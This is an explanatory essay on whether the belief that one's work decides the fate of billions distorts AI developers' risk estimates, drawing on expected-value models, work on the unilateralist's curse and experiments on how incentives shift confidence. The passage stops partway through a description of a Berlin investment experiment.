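# Whether believing that billions of lives depend on you distorts judgment of risk

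## The belief in question and how a distortion would show

Some people who work on advanced artificial intelligence (AI), meaning systems that could match or outdo humans at nearly all mental work, believe that their work will save humanity or decide whether it survives. Some of these people build such systems, and others want to stop them from being built. Many also publish estimates of how dangerous the technology is, and those estimates influence public debate and law. The question is whether the belief leads people to underestimate the danger, overestimate it, or neither.

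Three statements from 2026 illustrate the range of this belief. In January, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI "will test who we are as a species" and that he was "focused day and night" on steering away from the bad outcomes. On April 28, Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, testified that AI "could kill us all" (Roytburg, 2026). On September 8, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic because he thought AI companies were not acting responsibly (Huamani, 2026). He wrote in his post that the two companies were "gambling with our lives," a line the computer scientist Cal Newport quoted the next day in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

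Salvation framing is a convenient name for the belief that one's own work will save, or decide the fate of, a very large number of people. The label fits the three men unevenly. In a footnote to the essay, Amodei rejects both "prophecies of salvation and prophecies of doom." In the part of his post that Newport quotes, Coxon describes what he thought his colleagues were doing and doesn't claim that he could save anyone himself. So it helps to separate the parts of the belief before asking how it affects people.

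### Four parts of the belief

All three men share a view about the size of the stakes, meaning how many people the outcome would affect. A person can believe that number is huge and still think their own work makes no difference to the outcome.

The sense that the outcome depends on oneself varies much more. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and became a leading voice warning against superhuman AI, once posted online, "I think I can save the world" (quoted in an opinion piece in Ara, 2026). Amodei expresses less of this sense in his essay. He credits thousands of researchers with steering AI and argues that if one company does not build the technology, "others will do so nearly as fast." By that argument, the stakes are enormous, but any single builder adds little to the danger. An experiment that only raised the number of lives at stake would miss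 this difference.

People can also picture the outcome as a gain or as an averted loss. Amodei has done both. His earlier essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described what AI could add to medicine, prosperity and peace, while the 2026 essay is mostly about disasters to avoid. Such wording can strongly affect people's choices. In a 2025 literature review, *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, Davies and Roy-Stang describe a famous experiment about a disease that threatens 600 people. In it, 72 percent of participants chose a treatment when told that it would save 200 people, but only 22 percent chose the same treatment when told that 400 would die.

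The last part of the belief is that one is good. Musk testified that he could have started OpenAI as an ordinary company and chose a nonprofit "for the public good," according to SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had quit two months before his equity would have vested. Giving up the equity makes money an unlikely motive for his warning, but it doesn't show whether the warning is accurate. Founding a nonprofit is likewise little evidence of how well Musk judges the dangers of AI.

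### Four things the belief might change

Suppose a developer is about to release a new system. She puts the chance of a disaster at 1 percent, is sure of that figure, and goes ahead after the usual safety tests. She could be making a mistake in four places.

- Her probability estimate could be off. Perhaps the test results, read fairly, point to 10 percent. She could make this mistake while being suitably modest about it ("1 percent, but I wouldn't be shocked by 10"), and her willingness to run a 1 percent risk could be perfectly reasonable.
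- Her confidence could be off. Perhaps 1 percent is the best single figure, but the evidence is so thin that the true value could be a tenth of that or ten times as much. If she had to decide today and could learn nothing more, this would hardly matter: an even chance of 0.1 percent and 1.9 percent still averages out to 1 percent. It matters because somebody who is already sure sees no point in waiting for another month of tests.
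- Her risk tolerance could be off, meaning how much danger she will accept for a given benefit once she has estimated the danger. Here the 1 percent is correct and she is right to be sure of it, but the benefit is too small to justify it, or the people who would bear the harm never agreed to it.
- Her precautions could fall short. The estimate, the confidence and the willingness to accept 1 percent are all defensible, but a week of extra work would have cut the risk to half a percent and she didn't bother.

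Her risk judgment consists of the estimate and the confidence. A distortion is a change in a risk judgment that comes from something other than evidence about the risk, so only the first two items on the list can be distorted. A person can judge a danger accurately and still be too willing to accept it or too lazy to reduce it, which may be just as harmful.

Outsiders usually see only the decision to go ahead, and they naturally guess that the people who made it estimated the risk as low. That guess can be wrong. When Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), replied in public that he agreed about the danger. Newport quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, and as conceding that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. That doesn't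 look like an underestimate. Hubinger might have an unusual tolerance for risk, or he might think the danger would be worse if Anthropic stopped. Assessing such reasoning is a matter for expected-value arguments, which weigh each outcome by its probability.

### Telling a distortion from an honest disagreement

Calibration is the match between a person's stated confidence and how often they are right. Overconfident people are right less often than their stated confidence implies. A standard test asks for a range that the person is 98 percent sure contains a value that can be looked up, such as the height of the Statue of Liberty. Davies and Roy-Stang cite results in which such ranges contained the true value about 68 percent of the time. Nobody can run this test on forecasts of human extinction, because there is no series of past cases to score them against.

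Researchers can look for differences that the evidence doesn't explain, but a survey is a weak tool for this. If people with a strong sense of mission gave higher estimates of the risk of catastrophe, their sense of mission could be distorting their judgment. The result could equally follow from a belief that AI will be extremely powerful, which would make both the mission and the danger look bigger. People who already fear a catastrophe could also have taken up the mission because of that fear.

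A before-and-after survey has a related problem. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard event about a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They asked separately about the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment, confidence in that estimate, and how high a priority the problem should have. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median probability estimate after the event was 70 percent. Of those who had known little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the self-described experts, 20 percent lowered their estimate and none raised it. The newcomers may have raised their estimates because they learned something or because the mood of the evening swayed them, which would be a distortion. The results are consistent with both explanations.

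The cleanest test is to give all participants the same evidence about a risk and randomly select some to also read that billions of lives depend on their work. If the two groups' estimates differ by more than chance would produce, the added text caused the difference. That text must not contain hints about the risk itself, because a participant who reads that a machine could save billions may reasonably infer that it is powerful enough to hurt billions.

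### How to read the experiments

Four ideas from statistics come up whenever psychologists argue about results like these.

An effect size expresses the difference between two groups in units of their spread:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far individual answers typically lie from the average. If one group puts the chance of an accident at 30 percent on average, the other at 28, and the standard deviation is 10 points, then d is the 2-point difference divided by 10, or 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. A related measure, g, corrects for small samples. If the answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that a random member of the higher group gives a higher estimate than a random member of the lower group about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there is no effect. At 0.8 the figure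 is about 71 percent, so even with a large effect, the member of the lower group gives the higher estimate about 29 percent of the time.

Publication bias is the tendency for striking results to be published while null results go unpublished. It makes the average published effect larger than the real one.

Preregistration makes it harder for researchers to present a lucky find as something they had predicted, because they file their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the data. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a game in pairs, choosing each round between Safe and Unsafe development. Unsafe moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1 and paid more immediately, but it built up that player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the version. The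 results did not support the preregistered prediction that a higher maximum would make people play safer, since players facing 60 percent and players facing 90 percent chose Unsafe about equally often. A separate measure of each player's taste for risk didn't predict their choices either. An exploratory analysis then found that people chose Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so, and when they were falling behind. That is plausible, but because it wasn't predicted in advance, it deserves less trust until somebody preregisters it and finds it again.

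Replication means finding an effect again with new participants, and the effect is often smaller the second time. In the "Linda" problem, people rate it more likely that a woman is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, though the first can't be more likely than the second. Davies and Roy-Stang note that 85 percent made this error in the original study and about 58 percent in a later one, and that small incentives reduced it to 33 percent. Some well-known findings have replicated less well, including several on how subtle social cues change behavior.

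### Who has raised the question so far

People have long suspected that biases affect judgments of AI risk. In 2008 Yudkowsky himself reviewed more than a dozen biases relevant to global catastrophes. In 2018 the AI researcher Andrew Critch drafted a similar passage for a research agenda, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. Many findings in psychology had recently failed to replicate, so Critch favored biases with a better replication record. They included the illusion of control (overestimating one's influence over events), growing fond of whatever one sees often, sticking with a failing project, and expecting misfortune to hit other people rather than oneself. Most of these would lead developers to overestimate the safety of their own systems. A prospective coauthor asked Critch to remove the passage, worried that academic AI researchers would be too unfamiliar with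 cognitive science. Critch released it years later.

The review by Davies and Roy-Stang is longer and covers about twenty biases, with a suggested experiment for many of them, but it has no new data. It has no section on grandiosity, on values that people refuse to trade, or on whether doing good makes people careless afterwards, which are the ideas closest to salvation framing. It also gives no basis for predicting which way the errors should run, because it treats optimism and pessimism as biases that can coexist and vary from person to person. Researchers have named over 200 biases, so it is easy to find one that explains any estimate after the fact.

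The public argument has the same problem. Critch's list suggests that builders see too little danger. Newport guesses that a "technological salvation ideology" drives the AI companies, and he thinks their talk of extinction from current kinds of AI is overblown. On his account, the believers overestimate that danger and still race ahead. Amodei calls people who don't build AI systems every day "wildly miscalibrated" about how often neat theoretical stories turn out wrong. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that maps arguments about AI risk, records one claim that researchers deny the danger because it is unsettling and another that talk of extinction comes from the status anxiety of prominent men in science. These are all hypotheses about other people's minds, offered without a test.

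As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested salvation framing on AI builders. The race game comes closest in subject, but it varied the size of a private risk, and no lives depended on the players' choices. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) reports interviews with 35 IBM developers of AI products that act on a user's behalf about how they see and rank risks, but it includes no experiment. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected ratings from 272 specialists and acknowledges that their probabilities may be poorly calibrated and sensitive to framing, but does not measure by how much.

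Recruiting the right people is probably not the main obstacle to a direct test. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports forecasts from well over two hundred AI researchers in each of two framings, one that fixed the date and one that fixed the probability. A study of salvation framing could use the same kind of sample and vary a paragraph about billions of lives. Until someone runs that study, the evidence has to come from other people in other situations, and how far it applies to AI builders is a judgment call each time.

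## What a correct calculation says when billions of lives are at stake

To tell whether a judgment is distorted, we need an undistorted one to compare it with. The usual benchmark is to choose the action with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a company has a technology that would end all deaths, whether from disease, old age or accidents, and can release it now or in a year. Releasing it now adds some risk that it kills everyone. The question is how much added risk is worth accepting to release it a year earlier.

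### A break-even point

About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of about 8.2 billion. Counting only people now alive, releasing the technology a year sooner saves 60 million of them. An added extinction risk of p costs p × 8.2 billion lives on average. The two sides balance at:

p = 60 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.7 percent

Now suppose the true added risk is 2 percent and the company judges it to be 0.5 percent. By its own figures, going ahead loses 41 million lives and saves 60 million, for a net gain of 19 million. At the true risk, it loses 164 million, for a net loss of about 104 million. The company's arithmetic is correct, but its wrong risk estimate changes the decision because the break-even point lies between 0.5 and 2 percent. If it had judged a true risk of 8 percent to be 2 percent, it would have been wrong by the same factor and would have waited anyway.

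The number of lives at stake cancels out of this calculation. The 0.7 percent is the yearly death rate, and it would be the same on an island of 820 people where 6 die each year. In this example, a person who learns that billions of lives rather than hundreds depend on their work has no reason to accept a larger or smaller risk, and certainly no reason to estimate the risk differently.

The value of checking does grow with the number of lives at stake. Suppose the company thinks 0.5 percent and 2 percent are equally likely. The average, 1.25 percent, is above break-even, so it should wait out the year. But if a month of tests could show which figure is right, there is a 50 percent chance that they would show 0.5 percent, and the company could then release the technology eleven months early at a net gain of 14 million lives. On average the tests are therefore worth 7 million lives, a gain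 that an overconfident company forgoes. On the island they would be worth less than one life.

### How much the benefit is worth

The example assumes about the largest benefit imaginable. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from a more ordinary one, faster economic growth. He supposes that AI raises growth to 10 percent a year and brings a 1 percent chance of extinction for each year of use, and he says that he made up the risk figure.

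His rule for when to stop using the AI compares two ratios. The first is the value of a year of life divided by a year's spending, which for an average American is about $250,000 over $40,000, or roughly 6. The second is growth divided by risk, which here is 10. Using the AI is worthwhile as long as the first ratio is below the second. As people get richer, they value an extra dollar less and staying alive more, so the first ratio rises until it reaches 10 and using the AI is no longer worthwhile.

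How fast the ratio rises depends on risk aversion (γ). At γ = 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. The ratio then rises so slowly that society should run the AI for 40 years, until incomes have grown 55-fold, at a total extinction risk of about one in three. At γ = 2, it should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 percent. Misjudging the yearly risk by one percentage point can change the answer from 40 years of use to none. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, growth divided by risk is only 5, which is already below 6, so society should not use the AI at all, even at γ = 1.

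In a second version of the model the extinction risk comes all at once, and Jones calculates the highest risk worth accepting:

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited wealth at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

The figures for unlimited wealth are low because well-being has a ceiling at γ = 2. On Jones's scale, a year of life at today's income is worth 6 and a year with infinite wealth is worth 7. Gambling a sure 6 for a possible 7 breaks even at a risk of one in seven, or 14 percent. Incomes would also grow by 2 percent a year without AI, which brings people part of the way to the ceiling. This halves the gain from AI and lowers the break-even risk to 7 percent. Halving the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, makes such a difference because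 extra years of life don't run into the ceiling.

Counting future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk. Bostrom estimated, on what he considered conservative assumptions, that 10 million billion people could still live on Earth. If each of them counts as much as a person alive today, the break-even risk in the first example falls from 0.7 percent to about six in a billion. Jones found that with unlimited wealth and γ = 2, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7 to 3 percent if lifespans stay the same. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because all later generations would live longer too.

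These results differ so much because the choices differ. In the first example, waiting delays the technology by a year, so people born in future centuries lose almost nothing. In Jones's second model, society either adopts AI now or never gets its benefits. A developer who sees the choice as now or never will accept far more risk than one who sees it as this year or next, even if they agree about every probability.

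### How much waiting is worth

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) works through both kinds of choice. The paper mostly favors moving fast, which surprised many readers because Bostrom had spent much of his career warning about extinction. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, and notes that 170,000 people now die every day.

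In the now-or-never version, people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. An extinction risk of x is then worth taking, for people now alive, as long as:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

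Most of the paper is about when to launch. In its first example, waiting another year is right if the safety work done in that year cuts the extinction risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points. If the risk is 5 percent today and researchers can remove a fifth of what remains each year, the first year removes 1 point, the second 0.8 and the third 0.64. The best plan is therefore to wait two years and launch at a risk of 3.2 percent. The total risk at launch can be well above 0.7 percent because the threshold applies only to the reduction gained by waiting another year.

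Bostrom's formula uses the same logic but gives more weight to the harm of delay. When safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, he finds that a 5 percent risk justifies no delay, a 20 percent risk justifies eight months, and a 50 percent risk justifies 9.4 years. If safety work makes no progress, the best choice is to launch immediately even at a 95 percent risk, because waiting would not lower it.

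Bostrom overstates the deaths that occur during a wait because he spreads deaths evenly over the 40 years, so that 2.5 percent of people die each year. The actual share is 0.7 percent, since most people alive today are decades away from old age. Using that rate in his formula lengthens the wait from eight months to more than eleven years. This overshoots somewhat, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. The change of roughly a decade comes from a simplifying assumption that is unrelated to anyone's sense of mission.

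Other assumptions matter too. Discounting future years by 3 percent annually lengthens the eight months to 2.6 years. Bostrom also leaves out people not yet born, and he acknowledges that his earlier work found very long delays could be best when those people are counted. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) added pauses to Jones's model. Nine months later Houlden corrected an error in his code, and in the new version pausing was the best choice in some cases.

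Society can also spend money to lower the risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the value Americans place on avoiding small chances of death, which implies that avoiding a 1 percent risk of dying is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's income. In most of the scenarios he considers, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight.

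### Whether anyone may make this bet

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argues that AI companies have no right to take such gambles. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping an opening drawbridge, with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. He writes that any sane passenger would refuse, and that the driver, unlike the companies, at least asked.

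The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a 2 percent chance of extinction in exchange for continued AI development, and calls this number his "Faust parameter." Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2 percent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. A company could therefore judge the risk of each release correctly and still badly misjudge the risk of the whole series.

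He also thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a system, a burden physicists faced when they asked whether the first nuclear test could ignite the atmosphere. But he won't say exactly how small. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means 8,000 expected deaths, which he considers a lot for a single product. But he is wary of settling the matter by multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses, a method philosophers still argue about.

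Häggström's other main objection is about consent. In medicine, patients must agree to a risky treatment. If everyone on Earth had that right over new technology, a single refusal could stop any large project, so he asks for democratic consent instead. *Full speed ahead!*, his reply to Bostrom, criticizes the 2026 paper for not mentioning consent and argues that most people would reject even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. The surgery comparison is weakest on consent, because a patient with heart disease decides only for himself.

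Gambling without consent is a fault in risk tolerance, not in the estimate of risk, but Häggström also suspects distorted judgment. He worries that Amodei's wish to press ahead will make Bostrom's conclusions too easy for him to believe, though Häggström doesn't test this.

### When several developers decide separately

So far a single company has made the decision. Suppose instead that five developers could each release the technology on their own. The true added risk is 2 percent, so nobody should release it yet. The evidence is noisy, though, and each developer has a 20 percent chance of wrongly judging the project safe enough. Each one holds back with probability 0.8. If their errors are independent, all five hold back with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.33. The chance that at least one goes ahead is the rest:

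1 − (1 − 0.2)^5 ≈ 0.67

With one developer, the expected loss is 20 percent of 104 million lives, or about 21 million. With five, it is about 70 million, even though no developer is less careful.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this effect and gave the general formula, 1 − (1 − p)^N for N actors. It resembles a known problem with auctions, in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Armstrong (2016) also starts from this problem in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*. Bostrom and his coauthors give the European rabbit in Australia as one historical example. Many people could have introduced it, and Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, did so in 1859, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm."

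The actors in the model all want what is best for everyone, and their errors are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. But it takes only one of them to go ahead, and that will tend to be the most optimistic. A developer who goes ahead will therefore tend to have an estimate that is too optimistic, even if the group as a whole is perfectly calibrated, so a fair test for distorted judgment has to include the developers who held back.

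The 67 percent figure is an upper limit for real companies, because they read the same research and hire one another's staff, so their errors will overlap. If all five always made the same mistake, the chance would be 20 percent again. Overlapping errors also make a majority vote, the most obvious remedy, less effective. If the errors were independent, the vote would go wrong only when at least three of the five developers were wrong at once, which happens about 6 percent of the time. If the errors were identical, the vote would be wrong 20 percent of the time, as often as a single developer.

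The curse can also stop good projects. If any one of five regulators can block a beneficial technology, and each has a 20 percent chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one will block it. So a person who believes they alone can prevent a disaster should be as careful as one who believes they alone can bring about a cure.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position act alone less readily. In one version of their model, someone who is the only person able to act should go ahead whenever the estimated benefit is positive, but if four people are able to act, each should do so only if their estimate exceeds one standard deviation of the errors. They concede that history may not support such caution, since dissidents and whistleblowers who acted alone have often done good, but they add that people may remember the successes better than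 the failures. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes this historical record its main objection. Neither side has counted cases, and nobody would be left to record a failure that caused extinction.

### Distrusting the mind that reached the conclusion

All the calculations above assume that the person doing them can estimate the numbers without bias. Yudkowsky questioned this in his October 2008 essay *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)*. He argues that humans may have evolved to believe sincerely that they should take power for the good of the group, and then to use it for themselves. If so, the feeling that seizing power would help everyone is poor evidence that it would. People can't detect this bias in themselves by introspection, because the beliefs it produces look like facts to them. He proposes a rule against cheating to gain power for the good of the group,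 even when doing so would help the group. He still judges actions by their consequences, and he defends the rule because he thinks people who follow it do less harm than people who trust their own judgment about when to break it.

Yudkowsky gives no numbers, but invented ones show how the argument works. Suppose that breaking a basic moral rule for the greater good is best in 1 of every 1,000 cases where somebody considers it. Suppose people always recognize that case, but also wrongly conclude that they should break the rule in 2 percent of the others. Out of 1,000 cases, they would then conclude that the end justifies the means about 21 times and be right once.

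One objection is that this would forbid justified action in an emergency. In *Ethical Injunctions*, written later the same month, Yudkowsky proposes that one should never murder an innocent person who has helped, because a mistake is far more likely than a real exception. He then raises a hard case for his own rule. During the Second World War, Norwegian saboteurs sank a ferry to keep heavy water from the German nuclear program. The ferry's watchman had caught them on board and let them stay, believing they were fleeing the Gestapo. They decided not to warn him, and eighteen people died. Yudkowsky thinks Germany probably wouldn't have built a bomb anyway, yet he writes that he "can't say a word against it." He is left unsure whether he can endorse any absolute rule of this kind.

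The objection rules out an absolute ban on breaking the rule, but not a strong presumption against breaking it. Suppose that in the invented example, breaking the rule is right in 200 of 1,000 cases, as might happen in a war. The same 2 percent error rate now produces only 16 mistakes, and a person who decides to break the rule is right 93 percent of the time. How much people should distrust themselves depends on how common real emergencies are and how often people imagine them. Measurements of overconfidence are relevant to how often people imagine emergencies, but Yudkowsky's essays contain none.

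Yudkowsky argues that even a clever person who allows for their own bias and redoes the calculation is making the correction with the same biased mind. He adds that the people he has seen revise their ethics this way always made them more lenient.

His reasoning applies most strongly to acts that benefit the person who performs them. The saboteurs gained no power from sinking the ferry. A company that built superintelligence first would gain a great deal, so its leaders have more reason to distrust the thought that humanity needs them to win. A campaigner whose fame or funding depends on predicting catastrophe has a milder version of the same problem. But neither of them can use the argument to work out whether a 2 percent estimate should have been 1 percent or 10.

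### Why a large accepted risk is not proof of bias

In a 2023 interview that Häggström cites, Amodei put the existential risk from AI at 10 to 25 percent. In Jones's model, a quite cautious society (γ = 3) should accept a one-time risk of up to 26.5 percent if AI speeds up growth and also halves the death rate, but no more than 1.9 percent if AI only speeds up growth. Whether building AI at Amodei's odds makes sense depends on what he expects AI to do for medicine, how much risk waiting would remove, and whose lives he counts. People can disagree about all of these without being biased, so willingness to build AI at such odds doesn't by itself prove that a person's judgment is distorted.

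People also differ in how much risk they will accept. In slides on his results, Jones (2025) asks whether entrepreneurs are just "not very risk averse." Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even greater risks. A developer who estimates the danger accurately could go ahead for either reason.

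A low risk estimate isn't proof of bias either, since honest people can misread thin evidence.

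## Experiments that raise the stakes or the responsibility

Learning that more lives are at stake is no reason to change an estimate of risk, but people may change it anyway. Experiments can show whether they do, because the experimenter knows the right answer and can keep the evidence the same while raising the payment for being right or making a stranger bear the loss from a mistake. The stakes are usually money, so these experiments test parts of the belief that billions of lives depend on you, such as high stakes and responsibility for other people, but not the whole belief.

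### A euro to win or lose

Researchers at the University of Amsterdam built a task that separates the stake from the evidence. A participant sees two striped patches on a screen for 150 milliseconds and picks the one with the stronger contrast. The researchers use a practice session to fit the difficulty to each person's eyesight, so that the choice is hard for everyone. The participant learns only after choosing whether the stake is a euro to win, a euro to lose, or nothing. She then rates how sure she is of her choice, from 50 percent (a guess) to 100 percent.

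She does best by reporting her confidence honestly. The computer draws a random number between 50 and 100. If the number is below her stated confidence, her result depends on whether she picked the right patch. If it is above, her result depends on a lottery with that percentage chance of winning. Suppose she is really 70 percent sure but says 80, and the computer draws 75. Her result then depends on her own answer, which gives her a 70 percent chance of winning, when an honest rating would have given her a 75 percent chance. Understating her confidence can also lower her chance of winning.

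In the first experiment, 24 participants became more confident when they could win a euro and less confident when they could lose one, with a gap of about four percentage points. Accuracy didn't change, as the design intended, because the stake appeared too late to affect the choice. Since participants were overconfident on average, a possible gain made their calibration worse and a possible loss made it better. If stakes only made people more careful, overconfidence would have shrunk in both cases, and if people believed whatever they wanted to be true, confidence would have risen in both, since avoiding a loss is also welcome.

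Participants' confidence ratings also separated their right answers from their wrong ones better when something was at stake than when nothing was. A stake can therefore make people better at judging which of their answers are right and still push all their ratings in one direction.

The Amsterdam team ran three more experiments. When they paid for right choices instead of accurate confidence, the gap in confidence between winning and losing was again about four points, so misunderstanding the lottery rule can't explain it. When they compared 10 cents with 1 euro, switching from a loss to a gain raised confidence by about four points, while the amount changed it by only about one point per euro. In the last experiment, with amounts up to 2 euros, larger gains again raised confidence and larger losses lowered it.

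In *Motivational signals disrupt metacognitive signals in the human ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, Hoven, Brunner and colleagues (2022) repeated the task with 32 people in a brain scanner. The shift went in the same direction but was less than half as large, about 1.6 points between losing and winning. The team had expected one region behind the forehead to track both the money and the confidence, which would have helped explain the bias. But the region tracked confidence well when people could win and poorly when they could lose or had nothing at stake.

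How much incentives bias confidence depends on what the confidence is about, which matters for risk judgment. In *Monetary incentives bias confidence judgements less in the absence of choice*, Salem-Garcia, Massoni and colleagues (2024) had 100 people judge which way a cloud of dots was moving, while another 100 watched a computer make the judgment. Both groups then rated the chance that the judgment was right, with a pound to win or lose. The stake shifted the ratings in both groups, but less among those who only watched. A 2025 preprint, *Deciphering the effects of incentive motivation on probabilistic judgments*, similarly reports four experiments in which incentives biased people's confidence in their own decisions substantially more than their beliefs about outside events.

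If the laboratory results carry over, an AI developer who feels that a great deal depends on her is more likely to misjudge whether her tests were good enough to release a system than whether AI will cause a catastrophe within ten years. Her view of the tests is confidence in her own decision, while the forecast is mostly a belief about an outside event. She would be a little too sure of the tests when thinking about the diseases her system might cure, and less sure when thinking about the people it might kill. But the shifts in the laboratory were only a few points of confidence, which would not by themselves make a reckless release look safe.

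### A month's income for the right answer

Economists' standard reply to experiments with one-euro prizes is that people get things right once enough money is involved. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested this in Nairobi, where a research budget buys much larger stakes. They gave 1,236 university students questions that people reliably get wrong. The bonus for a right answer was 130 shillings (about $1.30) in some sessions and 13,000 shillings, or 108 percent of the median participant's monthly income, in others.

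One question was how likely a woman is to have breast cancer if she tests positive in a screening at age 40. One percent of women screened at that age have cancer. The test is positive for 80 percent of those who have it and for 9.6 percent of those who don't. Out of 1,000 women, about 8 with cancer and 95 without it will test positive, so the answer is 8 in 103, or just under 8 percent. Most people give a far higher answer because they neglect how rare the disease is. Anyone interpreting an alarm from a safety test faces the same problem.

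The other questions tested logic, the effect of an irrelevant number on an estimate, and the tendency to give the first answer that comes to mind. In one question of the last kind, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs 5.

With the large bonus, students spent 39 percent longer on each question. On puzzles like the bat and ball, the share of right answers rose from 38 to about 48 percent. Nothing else improved by a statistically significant amount. On screening-type questions worded in percentages, 11 percent of answers were right with the small bonus and about 8 percent with the large one, and the sample was big enough to rule out an improvement of more than four percentage points. An expert panel of 68 economists and Harvard students had expected more, predicting that raising the bonus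 from small to large would improve performance by about a quarter.

Enke and colleagues suspect that most of the students weren't looking at the problem in the right way, which is hard to fix by trying harder. Across all the questions, an additional minute of thought was associated with only about a one-percentage-point higher chance of a right answer. The results therefore give little support to the hope that someone who feels responsible for billions of lives will reason better because they try harder, or to the fear that high stakes make people reason worse.

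The students' confidence hardly differed between small and large bonuses, but this may not contradict the Amsterdam results. Enke and colleagues asked about confidence only at the end, on a scale from 0 to 7 and without paying for accuracy, so they could easily have missed a shift of a point or two out of a hundred. They also offered only gains, whereas the largest difference in Amsterdam was between gains and losses.

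### An exam that decides a school place

In *The Malleability of Motivated Beliefs*, Liu and Wang found that high stakes went together with accurate judgment among about 300 students in Baoding, a city in northern China. They studied the students in the week after their high school entrance exam, when the students had the answer keys but not their marks. Each student could apply to only one elite school. Those schools admit about 30 percent of students and are practically the only route to college, so a student who guessed her score badly could face the consequences for years.

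Liu and Wang asked the students to recall their scores from a mock exam a month earlier and to estimate their scores on the real one. The recalled scores were too high by 0.1 standard deviations on average, and 59 percent of the students remembered doing better than they had. They inflated their scores most in the subjects where they had done worst, which suggests that they were protecting their self-image and not just forgetting. But their estimates for the real exam were accurate on average, with an error of 0.04 standard deviations on the low side that could easily be chance.

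The students still relied on flattering memories. Their recalled mock scores predicted their estimates well, and their true mock scores, which they could have looked up, added almost nothing to the prediction. Liu and Wang calculated what the students would have estimated if they had combined these memories with what they knew about the real exam in the statistically correct way. The actual estimates were 0.12 standard deviations lower. Liu and Wang think that students sensed they were prone to optimism, without knowing where it came from, and lowered their estimates to compensate. Students who were less certain of their scores made larger reductions, while the top tenth, who were almost sure of a place, made none.

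Liu and Wang infer this correction from what their formula leaves unexplained; they did not observe it directly. They also compared two different tasks without randomly assigning students to high stakes, so something other than the stakes may have made the exam estimates better. The students were accurate on average, but 48 percent guessed too high and 49 percent too low.

Still, the result partly answers Yudkowsky's argument that people correct for their own bias with the same biased mind. A crude correction seems to have worked for these students as a group. But they had sat marked exams for years and had the answer key in front of them, so they could learn which way they usually erred and by roughly how much. People who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe have had no such practice, so they can't tell how large a correction to make.

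### When the losses fall on someone else

Guilt can also distort an estimate, even when little money is at stake. In *Risk-Taking under Limited Liability*, Bosch-Rosa, Gietl and Heinemann (2021) gave participants in Berlin 8 euros per round and let them invest any part of it. Before investing, participants saw a grid of 400 red and blue dots for eight seconds, too briefly to count them. The investment would earn 75 cents per euro if most of the dots were red and fail if most were blue.

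In the basic version, an investor lost all the money she had put in if her investment failed. In another version, she lost only a quarter of it, and an anonymous participant lost the rest. Each investor played both versions and saw grids with the same number of red dots, so an unbiased investor would have judged her chances equally good in both.

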